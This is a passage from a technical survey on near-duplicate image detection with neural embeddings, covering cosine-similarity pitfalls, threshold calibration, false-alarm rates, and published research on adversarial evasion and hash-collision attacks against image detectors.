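The embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Stretching the second axis tenfold gives (1, 10) and (1, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.10. Stretching the first axis instead gives (10, 1) and (10, 0), and the cosine rises to 0.995. Neither stretch changes the class scores if the weight on the stretched feature is divided by ten. For example, if a class gives the two features weights of 2 and 3, the first picture's score is 2 + 3 = 5. After the second axis is stretched, the weights become 2 and 0.3, and the score is still 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. The original network and the two rescaled ones would therefore give identical answers to every query, but the cosine similarity of these two pictures would be 0.71, 0.10 or 0.995 depending on the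 network.

Steck and colleagues proved their result for regularised linear models, such as those used to recommend films or products. Such a model learns embeddings for users and items, and multiplies them to predict who will choose what. Regularisation penalises large values during training. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of embeddings, D can be chosen freely. In the extreme case where the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

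Penalising each set separately, which resembles the weight decay common in deep learning, removes this freedom. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems because training combines several kinds of regularisation, but they did not prove this.

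Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the penultimate-layer embeddings of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by general invertible matrices, which can mix features as well as stretch them, and corrected the final layer to match. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosines changed by 0.05 on average, and roughly eight of each picture's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. With a stronger transformation, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the average change was 0.08 and about 37% of pictures got a different nearest neighbour.

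Cain chose these transformations, so the experiment shows how much cosines could vary between equivalent networks, but not how much they vary between networks trained in the ordinary way.

One reply is to normalise the embeddings during training. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves that if training forces every embedding to have length 1, the embeddings can't be stretched arbitrarily, because that would change some of their lengths. He counts CLIP and SimCLR as safe for this reason. But he concedes that scaling embeddings to length 1 afterwards doesn't fix a model trained without the constraint, and an ordinary classifier, which produces h(x), is trained without it.

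*IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) points out that CLIP's training compares images with captions, never with other images. The cosine between two CLIP image embeddings can still be computed, but nothing in the training directly makes it a good measure of how alike the images are. SimCLR's cosines are better suited to this because its training does compare images with each other.

If an operator downloads a trained network and leaves its weights alone, D is fixed and the same two pictures get the same score every time. The operator can then measure how well that score separates copies from other pictures. ResNet-50's F1 score of 0.85 on near-identical property photographs is a measurement of this kind, and it isn't wrong just because a rescaled network could have different cosines. But it would be a mistake to reuse a threshold from one encoder on another, or from one version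 of a network on a retrained one.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) gives direct evidence that scores don't transfer between encoders. It searched a large image collection and found pairs that CLIP scored above 0.8 and DINO below 0.5, as well as pairs with the opposite pattern. CLIP tended to match pictures that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even in different styles, while DINO put more weight on visual resemblance. Because the search was for disagreements, it doesn't show how common they are. The encoders' different training probably explains these cases better than arbitrary scaling does, but either would prevent a threshold of 0.8 from transferring.

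### When a few directions dominate

The inner product adds up contributions from all directions, so a direction in which embeddings vary widely can dominate the result. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) studied when this makes cosine unreliable by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets. Each measure's score was its Spearman rank correlation with the reference labels, which is 1 when both order the sentence pairs identically.

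The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 on the ten encoders whose variance was well spread, and by 0.055 on the nine whose variance was concentrated in a few directions. GPT-2, an early language model, was the most extreme case. A single coordinate held 41% of its variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

The share of variance in the largest coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the advantage of the alternatives, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine of random pairs. A high average cosine is therefore a weaker warning sign than concentrated variance, at least on this linear measure.

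Parupudi then removed the ten dominant directions from each encoder's embeddings. On the concentrated encoders, cosine's agreement score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. This is fairly strong evidence that the dominant directions were responsible for the advantage, although removing them also removes any other information they hold. On the well-spread encoders, removing the dominant directions made cosine slightly worse.

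The closest counterpart for images is a study by Magistri and colleagues of the linear layer that produces CLIP's final embeddings. They combined the weights of the image and text versions of this layer to find directions that the layers stretch unusually strongly or weakly. The most strongly stretched directions gave almost all pairs of pictures high cosines, whether or not the pictures matched. Removing the directions at both extremes improved image retrieval on 13 datasets, and one common CLIP model's average score rose from 46.3 to 52.8 out of 100.

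In a separate test with dogs and cats, the same correction reduced the overlap between dog-to-dog and dog-to-cat similarities from 0.464 to 0.293, where 1 means the two distributions coincide. This confirms that a few directions can distort cosine similarities for images too. However, most of these datasets define a match as two pictures of the same category, such as one species of bird. A correction that brings different dogs closer together relative to cats could leave near-duplicate detection unchanged or make it worse. The study also used only cosine similarity, so it can't show whether another measure would have done better on the original embeddings.

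### Alternatives to a plain cosine

Whitening corrects both the directions and their scale by giving the embeddings the same variance in every direction. It multiplies each embedding, usually after subtracting the mean, by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The rescaling argument doesn't apply to whitened embeddings, because stretching a feature tenfold changes Σ to match and leaves the whitened cosines unchanged. Cain therefore describes whitening as a way to fix the coordinates. Two separately trained encoders can still disagree after whitening, since they may have learned different features.

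A drawback of whitening is that it enlarges directions with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise. In Cain's experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening enlarged the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If recompressing a picture changes its embedding along a weak direction, whitening may move two close copies apart. Σ is also hard to estimate for an embedding of 2,048 numbers, because the matrix has about two million distinct entries. Morra and Lamberti used whitened embeddings in their duplicate search, so whitening is practical, but their scores don't isolate its effect.

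Magistri and colleagues tested a related correction that evens out the strengths in the weights of CLIP's final image layer without using data variance. It raised the same CLIP model's retrieval score from 46.3 to 49.0, less than half the gain from removing the extreme directions.

Rank-based measures compare only the order of the numbers within each vector. The vectors (100, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3) have a cosine of 0.9996 because the first number dominates, but their rank correlation is only 0.2. In Parupudi's tests, rank correlation alone gained 0.053 over cosine on the concentrated encoders, almost as much as choosing the best alternative each time.

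Rank correlation is less obviously suitable for a ResNet's embeddings. Many features may be close to zero for a given image, and their order could then depend on noise, yet rank correlation gives a swap among them the same weight as a swap among strong features. Stretching one feature can also change its rank, so the rescaling argument applies to rank-based measures too.

Another way to use ranks is to keep the cosine but report it as a percentile. To check for traces of deleted training records, Cosma and Finke find the highest cosine between a deleted record and any retained record. They then calculate the share of retained records whose own nearest neighbour is no closer than that. The percentile shows whether a score is unusual for a given encoder, since 0.97 might be ordinary for one and exceptional for another. But it separates very close pairs poorly, because every score above the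 highest value in the reference set gets 100%.

Learned perceptual distances are trained on people's judgments of similarity. LPIPS compares the grids from several layers of a trained network, position by position, and weights the differences so that their total agrees with people's choices about which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. Because it uses early layers and doesn't pool away positions, it can detect detail that h(x) loses. But it needs the full grids for each image, so comparing a new image with millions of stored ones takes much more storage and computation than it would with one short vector per image. DreamSim combines embeddings from several encoders, including CLIP and DINO, and adjusts them to fit human judgments about generated images. It still uses cosine similarity to compare the results, so it mainly changes the embedding.

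Both distances are designed to match human judgments of image similarity, so even one that matched them perfectly would score an attack query and its original as nearly identical.

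## Choosing the similarity threshold

Published thresholds for near-duplicate images vary. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline that groups repeated illustrations from scanned books, counting two pictures as duplicates at a cosine of 0.86 or above. *Pixelis* (2026) uses 0.93 to keep copies of its test images out of a stored collection. Neither number is a safe default, because a threshold doesn't transfer between encoders and depends on the pictures. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that, in tests on pairs of texts, a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

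### Calibration step by step

Calibration means setting the threshold from measured scores. The operator first decides what false positive rate they can handle. If a service receives a million harmless queries a day and its staff can review 100 alarms a day, that rate is 0.01%.

The operator then collects a sample of harmless images that resemble the expected traffic, along with a store of images as large as the one the detector will search. They remove any sample image that has a real near-duplicate in the store. For each remaining image, they record only its highest similarity to anything in the store. They then set the threshold so that the tolerated share of these scores lies above it. With 100,000 sample images and a tolerated rate of 0.01%, ten scores should exceed the threshold, so it should lie between the tenth and eleventh highest. Because ten is a small count, the true rate could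 easily be half the target or nearly twice it. A larger sample would narrow that range.

The top scores matter because the closest stored image triggers the alarm. An average over all pairs is much lower and can make a loose threshold look strict. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) compared 8,012 photographs of skin lesions using DINOv2 embeddings. The similarity between a photograph and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.905, so a threshold of 0.90 would flag a typical harmless photograph.

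Before fixing the threshold, someone needs to look at the highest-scoring pairs in the sample and remove any real duplicates. Morra and Lamberti excluded the near-duplicates they knew about when they collected lookalike pairs for their tests, but visual inspection showed that 2.2% of the lookalikes in the insurance collection and 2.4% of those in the Flickr collection were still real near-duplicates. If an operator aims for a false-positive rate of 0.1% on such a sample, the highest-scoring 0.1% of pairs could all be real near-duplicates. The threshold would then be far too high, and the detector would miss slightly altered copies.

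The resulting rate does not cover harmless near-duplicates such as re-uploads and video frames.

### How false alarms grow with the store

Suppose two unrelated images have a probability p of scoring above the threshold. A query that the detector compares with n stored images then produces np false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

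For p equal to one in a million, this gives:

| Stored images | Average false matches per query | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

Flagging only 1% of harmless queries against a million stored images would require a false-match rate of about one in a hundred million per comparison. The threshold also has to be reset as the store grows, because one that flags 1% of harmless queries against 100,000 images would flag about 9.6% against a million.

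Morra and Lamberti's best false-match rate on the Flickr photographs was 1.43 per million pairs, which would mean 1.4 false matches for every query against a million images. Searching a whole collection for duplicates is harder because the number of pairs grows with the square of the collection's size. They calculate that even a rate of one in a billion would produce 500 false matches in a collection of a million images.

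The 63% chance of a false alarm assumes that false matches are independent, though the average number of false matches doesn't depend on that assumption. Some images, known as hubs, resemble many others. Suppose one query in a hundred falsely matches a hundred stored images and the rest match none. The average is still one false match per query, but only 1% of queries raise a false alarm. Real stores probably fall between these cases. Morra and Lamberti found that certain types of image were more prone to false matches. For one encoder on the insurance photographs, the number of false matches per query was 20 times what they had predicted from each query's single nearest neighbour.

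Hubs also distort calibration when an operator treats every pair of sample images as independent evidence. In a sample of 1,000 images, each image appears in 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so one hub can raise hundreds of scores at once. The sample therefore provides less evidence for estimating a rate of one in 100,000 than 499,500 independent pairs would. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, tested this on six image collections with eight encoders, including versions of ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2. The task was to decide whether two pictures showed the same product, landmark, bird species or other category. Setting the threshold from all pairs gave false positive rates of up to 2.87 times the target. A standard confidence bound, which should have failed in 5% of calibrations, failed in as many as 55%. It did worse with more calibration images, because it treated the extra pairs as independent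 evidence.

Khazem proposes a method that ranks each new pair instead of fixing a threshold in advance. It adds the two new images to the m calibration images, computes the similarity of every pair among the m + 2 images, and declares a match only if the new pair ranks within the top fraction α. If the new images are unrelated and come from the same population as the calibration images, their pair is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the average false positive rate is at most α. A target rate of one in a million requires at least a million pairs, and therefore about 1,400 calibration images of different things.

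This guarantee is for comparing one pair, so it doesn't directly cover a search through a large store. Recording one top score per query, as described above, avoids the double counting as long as the queries are independent samples and the store stays the same. Both approaches depend on the calibration images resembling the real traffic. When Khazem calibrated on six product categories and tested on six others, the false positive rate of the ranking method ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its target. The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate lookalikes.

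### Why most alarms can be false

Harmless queries usually far outnumber attack queries, so a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of queries belong to attacks and the detector flags 97% of those. Out of 100,000 queries, it flags 970 of the 1,000 attack queries. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, it also flags 198 of the 99,000 harmless queries. The precision, the share of alarms that are real, is then 970/1,168, or about 83%. At a false positive rate of 20%, the detector flags 19,800 harmless queries and the precision falls to about 5%.

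In general, if attacks make up a share π of the traffic,

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

If attacks made up only 0.01% of traffic, the better of the two detectors would also have a precision of about 5%. Its detection rate and false positive rate would not change, so an operator needs an estimate of how common attacks are to work out the precision.

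Kumarasinghe and colleagues needed a threshold for rejecting generated skin lesion images that were too close to a training photograph. They calibrated it on real photographs, since the archive contains several photographs of many lesions and records which ones show the same lesion. The 8,012 photographs form about 32 million pairs, and 117,751 of these had a cosine of at least 0.90. Only 776 of those, or 0.66%, showed the same lesion. The false positive rate was only about 0.36% per pair, but there were so many pairs of different lesions that false positives far outnumbered true matches.

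Precision was 96.2% at a threshold of 0.97. However, a higher threshold misses more matches. A threshold of 0.94 found only 41.5% of the same-lesion pairs that scored at least 0.90, and 0.97 can't have found more. These shares are optimistic because the calculation left out any same-lesion pairs that scored below 0.90.

### A calibrated threshold on medical images

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested whether images used to evaluate medical AI models also appeared in a public collection of 1.85 million figures from medical articles, which developers often use for training. They computed embeddings with two versions of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text in a similar way to CLIP. They used nearest-neighbour calibration and then checked the flagged images by eye.

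To set the threshold, they sampled 5,000 figures from the collection and found the nearest neighbour of each among the rest. They used the 1% quantile of these distances as the cut-off, so 1% of the sampled figures were closer than this to another figure. The cut-offs were cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.0180 for the smaller encoder and 0.0154 for the larger one, which correspond to similarities of about 0.982 and 0.985.

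In SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions about them, the smaller encoder flagged 19 images and the larger one flagged 4, 20 different images in all. Xu and colleagues compared each with its match. Nineteen of the 20 pairs showed the same view, such as a chest X-ray from the front, but of different patients. The remaining pair might have been a duplicate. Radiologists did not review these judgments, but differences in anatomy, markings and dates support them.

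Image pairs with similarities above 0.98 were therefore almost never copies. They probably scored so high because X-rays of the same body part share their framing, pose and lack of colour, and the encoders put little weight on what distinguishes one patient from another. Real duplicates among the 5,000 sampled figures can't explain the false matches, because they would have made the cut-offs stricter.

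The share of flagged images also varied widely with the type of image:

| Images compared with the medical figures | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| VQA-RAD, another medical set | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 everyday photographs | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 paintings | 0% | 0% |

The nominal rate was 1% in every case. Even the closest everyday photograph was 3.7 times the cut-off distance away with the smaller encoder and 6 times with the larger one. An operator who calibrates on mixed traffic could meet a 1% target overall while flagging a large share of one hospital's uploads. Calibrating separately for each type of image would reduce this problem, but the higher threshold for X-rays would miss more altered copies of X-rays.

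### A theorem on detection and false positives

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to derive a formal limit on how good the trade-off between detection and false positives can be. They consider a detector that turns each image x into features H(x) and flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of those of a stored query. A cosine threshold on unit-length embeddings is a detector of this kind.

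The attacker sends an image x and then a noisy copy x + δ. The noise δ adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation β to each of the d colour values. The theorem assumes that H never shrinks or stretches distances beyond fixed limits:

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

This is a two-sided Lipschitz condition, with a lower constant K_L and an upper constant K_U. If the detector catches the noisy copy, the features of x and x + δ are at most τ apart. The left inequality then implies that K_L‖δ‖ ≤ τ, so

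detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L)

A larger τ allows more detection, but the false positive rate α limits how large τ can be. Here α is the chance that two natural images have features within τ of each other. The right inequality guarantees such a match whenever K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ τ, so

α ≥ P(‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ τ/K_U)

Let M be the average distance between two natural images. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has mean M exceeds a value a with probability at most M/a. For example, if the average distance is 100, at most half of all pairs can be more than 200 apart. Setting a = τ/K_U gives α ≥ 1 − K_U M/τ, which rearranges to

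τ ≤ K_U M/(1 − α)

Putting this largest possible τ into the limit on detection gives the theorem:

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α))

Hooda and colleagues write the right-hand side with an incomplete gamma function, which is the exact formula for the length of Gaussian noise. The derivation is valid if the assumption holds, but it does not establish whether the limit is ever low enough to matter.

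For a standard ResNet-50 input, d is 150,528 and its square root is about 388. The length of the noise is therefore very close to 388β, and the limit drops clearly below 100% only when 388β exceeds (K_U/K_L) × M. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and those of two unrelated pictures typically differ by 0.3, M is about 388 × 0.3, or 116. Since K_U can't be smaller than K_L, β would have to exceed about 0.3, making the noise as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. At β = 0.01, the noise has a length of only 3.9 and the limit is essentially 100%, so the theorem doesn't usefully limit detectors facing realistic attacks.

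The false positive rate also has very little effect on the limit. Cutting α from 1% to one in a million changes 1/(1 − α) from 1.01 to 1.000001, so the distance in the theorem shrinks by only 1%. Because α is a rate per pair, it must be tiny for a detector with a large store, and in that range the formula hardly changes. The weak step is Markov's inequality, which uses only the average distance between images and doesn't account for how rarely unrelated images are nearly identical.

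The assumption is also false for penultimate-layer embeddings. A positive K_L would require any two different images to have different embeddings, but ResNet-50 maps 150,528 numbers to 2,048. Its layers compute weighted sums, averages and maxima, so the network behaves like a linear map for small enough changes around almost any image. A linear map between these dimensions has at least 148,480 independent directions in which its output doesn't change. A small step in one of them changes the image but leaves h(x) exactly the same, so K_L must be 0 and the theorem gives no limit.

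A weaker version could still hold. The proof uses K_L only to compare an image with its noisy copy, and random noise almost never lies entirely in those unchanging directions. If the lower inequality holds for some positive K_L in all but a fraction η of cases, the same proof gives the original limit plus η. Someone would have to measure K_L and η for each encoder, and the new limit would still be too loose at realistic noise levels.

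Hooda and colleagues also analyse a toy detector that rounds every colour value to the nearest whole number and flags only exact matches. Their published upper limit on its detection rate uses the chance that noise moves every value into a different bin, although one changed value is enough to avoid detection. The limit is valid but much looser than necessary. For an image of 3,072 values and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 bin widths, it is practically 100%. The chance that at least one value changes bin is about 93%, so the corrected limit is about 7%. This shows much more clearly why a detector has to tolerate small differences, and therefore some false positives.

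### Measured trade-offs with hash features

The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off than the general theorem is, but they don't use neural embeddings. Hooda and colleagues tested the features of two published detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, because both were available for small and large images. Blacklight groups colour values from 0 to 255 into bins 50 wide, slides a window along them and computes a SHA-256 hash of each window. It keeps 50 hashes per image and compares images by how many hashes they share. PIHA blurs the image, keeps only the hue, sums the values in each 7 × 7 pixel block and encodes how each block compares with its neighbours.

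They measured false positives on a million images from TinyImages, a collection of 32-pixel pictures, and a million from ImageNet, except for PIHA on ImageNet, where they extrapolated from 100,000 images. They measured detection rates by adding noise to 100 images. Detection and false positive rates rose together in every setting, as expected with a single threshold. With stronger noise, keeping the same detection rate meant accepting more false positives, and both detectors did poorly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01.

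PIHA detected more noisy queries than Blacklight, and Hooda and colleagues link this difference to the ratio K_U/K_L. They compared feature distance with pixel distance for 10,000 noisy pairs, and the ratio between the two varied more for PIHA, which suggests a larger K_U/K_L. This is weak support for the theorem because a larger K_U/K_L only raises the upper limit on detection, and the two detectors differ in many other ways.

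The experiments also confirmed that the attacker loses accuracy by spreading the queries out, since following a direction estimated from noisier queries increased the classifier's error less. Adding noise therefore lets an attacker evade these detectors more often, but the attack needs more queries or progresses more slowly.

These noise levels may not carry over to penultimate-layer embeddings, because a SHA-256 hash changes completely when one value in its window crosses the edge of a bin, while the embedding h(x) changes gradually with the image. An operator using embeddings would have to repeat the measurement with their own encoder and record the detection rate at the chosen false positive rate for several noise strengths.

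## How adversarial changes move an embedding

Random noise is a convenient way to test a detector, but attackers can choose how they change an image. Some of these changes flip the label while barely moving the embedding, and others move the embedding almost to that of an unrelated image.

### A flipped label at a cosine of 0.999

Suppose a classifier labels a picture as class a, and class b has the second-highest score. Let w_a and w_b be the rows of the final weight matrix W for these two classes. If we ignore the added constants, the margin between the two scores is

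margin = (w_a − w_b) · h

The label changes when the embedding h crosses the plane on which this margin is zero. The shortest distance from h to the plane is

r = margin / |w_a − w_b|

Take an embedding of length 10, a margin of 0.5 and |w_a − w_b| = 1. Softmax would give the two classes probabilities of about 62% and 38% if the other classes were negligible, and r is 0.5. A move of length r can turn h by at most the angle whose sine is r/|h|. After the shortest move that flips the label, the cosine between the old and new embeddings is therefore at least

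√(1 − (r/|h|)²) = √(1 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

Recompressing the same picture might also move its embedding by 0.5, but parallel to the plane. The cosine would again be about 0.999, and the label would stay the same. A score near 1 therefore can't show that a change was harmless, because the label depends on which way the embedding moves and the cosine measures only how far it turns.

An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer has to move the embedding further. Changing a margin of 0.5 for class a into a margin of 5 for class b, a probability of over 99%, takes a move of at least 5.5, and the shortest such move gives a cosine of about 0.87. The embedding also has to move further when the original classification is confident. If the margin starts at 5, the embedding must move by 5 to reach the plane, where the cosine is again about 0.87. Attacks that start or stay close to the boundary therefore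 give the highest similarities, as many query-based attacks do when they blend each new image back towards the original.

These are the shortest possible moves, and an attacker who can only change pixels may not be able to make them. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) examined images that an attack had altered just enough to change the label given by CaffeNet, an older convolutional network. Only 39% of the penultimate-layer features active in either the original or the altered image were active in both. That is a larger disturbance than the calculation requires, although features can switch on or off at low values without changing the embedding's direction much.

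*FDA* (2019), by contrast, observes that attacks aimed only at the class scores often produce a label similar in meaning to the true one, or leave the true label with a fairly high score. The deep features of such images may still be good enough for tasks such as captioning. This is roughly what one would expect if the embedding had moved a short way across a nearby decision boundary.

### Why random noise is a poor guide to the worst case

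The effect of a small change d on the embedding is approximately Jd, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every embedding number with respect to every colour value. For ResNet-50, J has 2,048 rows and 150,528 columns. Only the part of Jd at right angles to h turns the embedding, because the rest just makes it longer or shorter. If P is the operation that removes the part along h, the angle in radians is about |PJd|/|h|. Since 1 − cos is roughly half the square of a small angle,

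cos ≈ 1 − |PJd|² / (2|h|²)

PJ stretches changes in some directions much more than in others. At most 2,047 independent directions have any effect, because the embedding has 2,048 dimensions and P removes one. Call the stretch factors in these directions s₁, s₂ and so on, with s₁ the largest. Random noise spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all 150,528 dimensions of the image, and most of it has no effect. A chosen change can put everything into the first direction:

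average for random noise: |PJd|² = |d|² (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₂₀₄₇²) / 150,528

worst case: |PJd|² = |d|² s₁²

The largest of 2,047 numbers is at least their average, so the worst change moves the embedding at least 150,528/2,047, or about 73, times as much as random noise of the same size, measured in squared length. In ordinary length, the factor is about 8.6. If random noise turns the embedding by 2.6 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.999 to the original, the worst change of the same size turns it by at least about 22 degrees and lowers the cosine to about 0.93 or less.

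The true gap is probably much larger, because 73 is the minimum, which occurs when all the stretch factors are equal. If the largest one contributed 10% of the sum, the ratio would be about 15,000 in squared length and 123 in length. The minimum also depends on how many numbers the encoder outputs. For a picture of the same size, it rises to about 295 if the embedding has 512 numbers. Random noise is therefore a worse guide to the worst case when an embedding has fewer numbers, though such an embedding doesn't necessarily move further overall.

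Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, compared Gaussian noise with adversarial changes. They searched 5,063 images for photographs of particular Oxford buildings, using a ResNet-101 encoder fine-tuned for retrieval. With the original pictures as queries, mean average precision was 74.42, where 100 means that every relevant picture ranks above every irrelevant one. Noise lowered it only to 71.45, while adversarial changes lowered it to 2.31. The noise was slightly more visible, leaving a structural similarity (SSIM) to the original of 0.652, compared with 0.687 for the adversarial changes, where 1 means identical. Both changes were fairly large, but a smaller adversarial change with an SSIM of 0.754 still lowered mean average precision to 18.00.

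The task was to find other photographs of the same building, so these figures don't measure how often near-duplicates are missed. In a test with queries cropped to the building, shrinking the altered pictures to half size also undid much of the effect, raising precision from 3.93 to 55.91, compared with 65.09 for unaltered pictures shrunk the same way.

Random noise is a fair model of the noisy copies sent in many query-based attacks, because the attacker draws that noise at random, but not of changes chosen by an attacker who knows the encoder and wants to evade detection. A detector that catches 99% of randomly altered copies could miss nearly all of this attacker's copies.

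The Jacobian describes how an embedding responds only to very small changes in the image, so it doesn't limit how far larger changes can move the embedding. Sabour and colleagues tried to move one picture's embedding onto another's using only the linear approximation at the starting picture, and the remaining distance never fell below about 80% of the original distance. When they used the full network, it fell to 50% or less at all but the earliest layers.

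### Near-identical images that score far apart

A detector misses a match when two images look the same to a person but have embeddings far apart. Some evidence on this comes from NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 for recognising known child sexual abuse images on users' devices. NeuralHash computes an embedding of 128 numbers and produces a 96-bit fingerprint by recording which side of each of 96 planes the embedding lies on. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and tested it.

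The planes pass through the origin, so the bits depend only on the embedding's direction, as cosine similarity does. The probability that a randomly placed plane separates two embeddings is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If Apple's planes behave like random ones, the share of bits that change under an ordinary edit gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the original and edited embeddings. Struppek and colleagues report the bit changes for over a million ImageNet pictures, and the last column below converts them to estimated cosines.

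| Edit | Bits changed, on average | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 2% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by one degree | just over 5% | 0.99 |
| Shift by 32 pixels in both directions | 11% | 0.94 |
| Mirror image | 29% | 0.61 |
| Doubled contrast | 37% | 0.40 |

Mirroring a photograph is harmless and very common, yet it probably moves this embedding much further than a label-flipping attack needs to, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that an image is adversarial. Struppek and colleagues suspect that Apple trained the network mostly on colour changes.

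They also made adversarial changes to 10,000 images. Every image's fingerprint changed, and the average SSIM to the original was 0.9999, so the changes were practically invisible. But one changed bit counted as a success, so a successful attack need not have lowered the cosine similarity much. By the rule above, two images with a cosine of 0.999 would differ in at least one of the 96 bits about three-quarters of the time.

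A harder version of the test required the attack to change more than half the bits. The attack still succeeded on every picture, with an average SSIM of about 0.96. For an ordinary pair of pictures, that many differing bits would imply an angle of around 90 degrees between their embeddings. The angle may have been smaller here, because an attack on the fingerprint can concentrate on the planes that are easiest to cross.

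### Collisions between unrelated images

The opposite failure is a collision, in which two images with different content have nearly the same embedding. Sabour and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to the network can create one on purpose. They altered a source picture so that its embedding approached that of an unrelated guide picture. They changed each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the altered picture still looked like the source to a person.

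At CaffeNet's penultimate layer, the altered picture's distance from the guide fell to an average of 12% of its original value with a limit of 10, and 32% with a limit of 5. These are straight-line distances. If the original distance equals the length of the guide's embedding, as it does for two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.5, they imply a cosine between the altered picture and the guide of at least 0.99 with a limit of 10 and 0.95 with a limit of 5.

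In a test on 100 pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label. In GoogLeNet, another network, the altered picture's embedding had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's embedding in 87% of cases. This is a problem for detectors that check a single image for an abnormal embedding, since the altered picture's embedding may be normal.

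The same alteration makes a detector miss a match when it compares the altered picture with the source, and report a false match when it compares the altered picture with the guide. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that one image can look like a case of too much sensitivity or too little, depending on the picture it is compared with.

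Training doesn't seem to be the main cause of these collisions. Sabour and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with random orthogonal weights and got almost the same distances at the penultimate layer. This fits the Jacobian argument, in which the minimum gap between random and chosen changes depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. But the method often failed on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, and at the penultimate layer of a network retrained on a narrow collection of photographs.

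Collision attacks also succeed against systems built to find duplicates. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2021), Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer tested 256-bit fingerprints, some computed from the penultimate layers of ImageNet networks and others by simple fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if every bit of the altered image's fingerprint matched the target's.

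| Source of the fingerprint | Finds the original of a mildly altered picture | Forced exact collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules (three methods) | 61–62% | 97–100% |
| AlexNet | 77.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 87.6% | 95.7% |

Random pairs of images shared a fingerprint only 0.2% of the time with the weakest simple method, and practically never with the others. ResNet-50 is clearly better than the simple methods at recognising images after ordinary alterations, but this did not protect it against alterations chosen by an attacker. On average, the attack needed smaller changes to force a collision with the neural networks than with the simple methods, so good performance on ordinary alterations is weak evidence of security.

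An exact collision between fingerprints doesn't prove that the embeddings have a cosine near 1, because a fingerprint records only which side of each boundary a value falls on. Struppek and colleagues' 90.81% collision rate for NeuralHash also comes from an easier task than matching a fixed target, because each attack aimed at the closest of 20,580 fingerprints of dog pictures. Sabour and colleagues measured distances between the embeddings themselves, so their results are better evidence about cosine similarity.

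Some collisions are accidental. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) describes searches of public images that found different, unmodified pictures with the same NeuralHash fingerprint. An attacker can also create a collision that affects other people. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe an attacker who alters a picture that moderators are likely to add to a list of banned images, so that the list also blocks a harmless, widely shared photograph.

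Using two encoders gives some protection if they are different enough. On average, over half of the images that Sabour and colleagues made for one network also fooled another, but the second network usually didn't assign the guide's label. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that collisions transferred well between similar networks and much less well between neural and simple fingerprints, so they suggest combining the two kinds of fingerprint. They also recommend keeping the encoder secret, which is hard for operators who use the public weights of ResNet-50 or CLIP.

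### One image close to many queries

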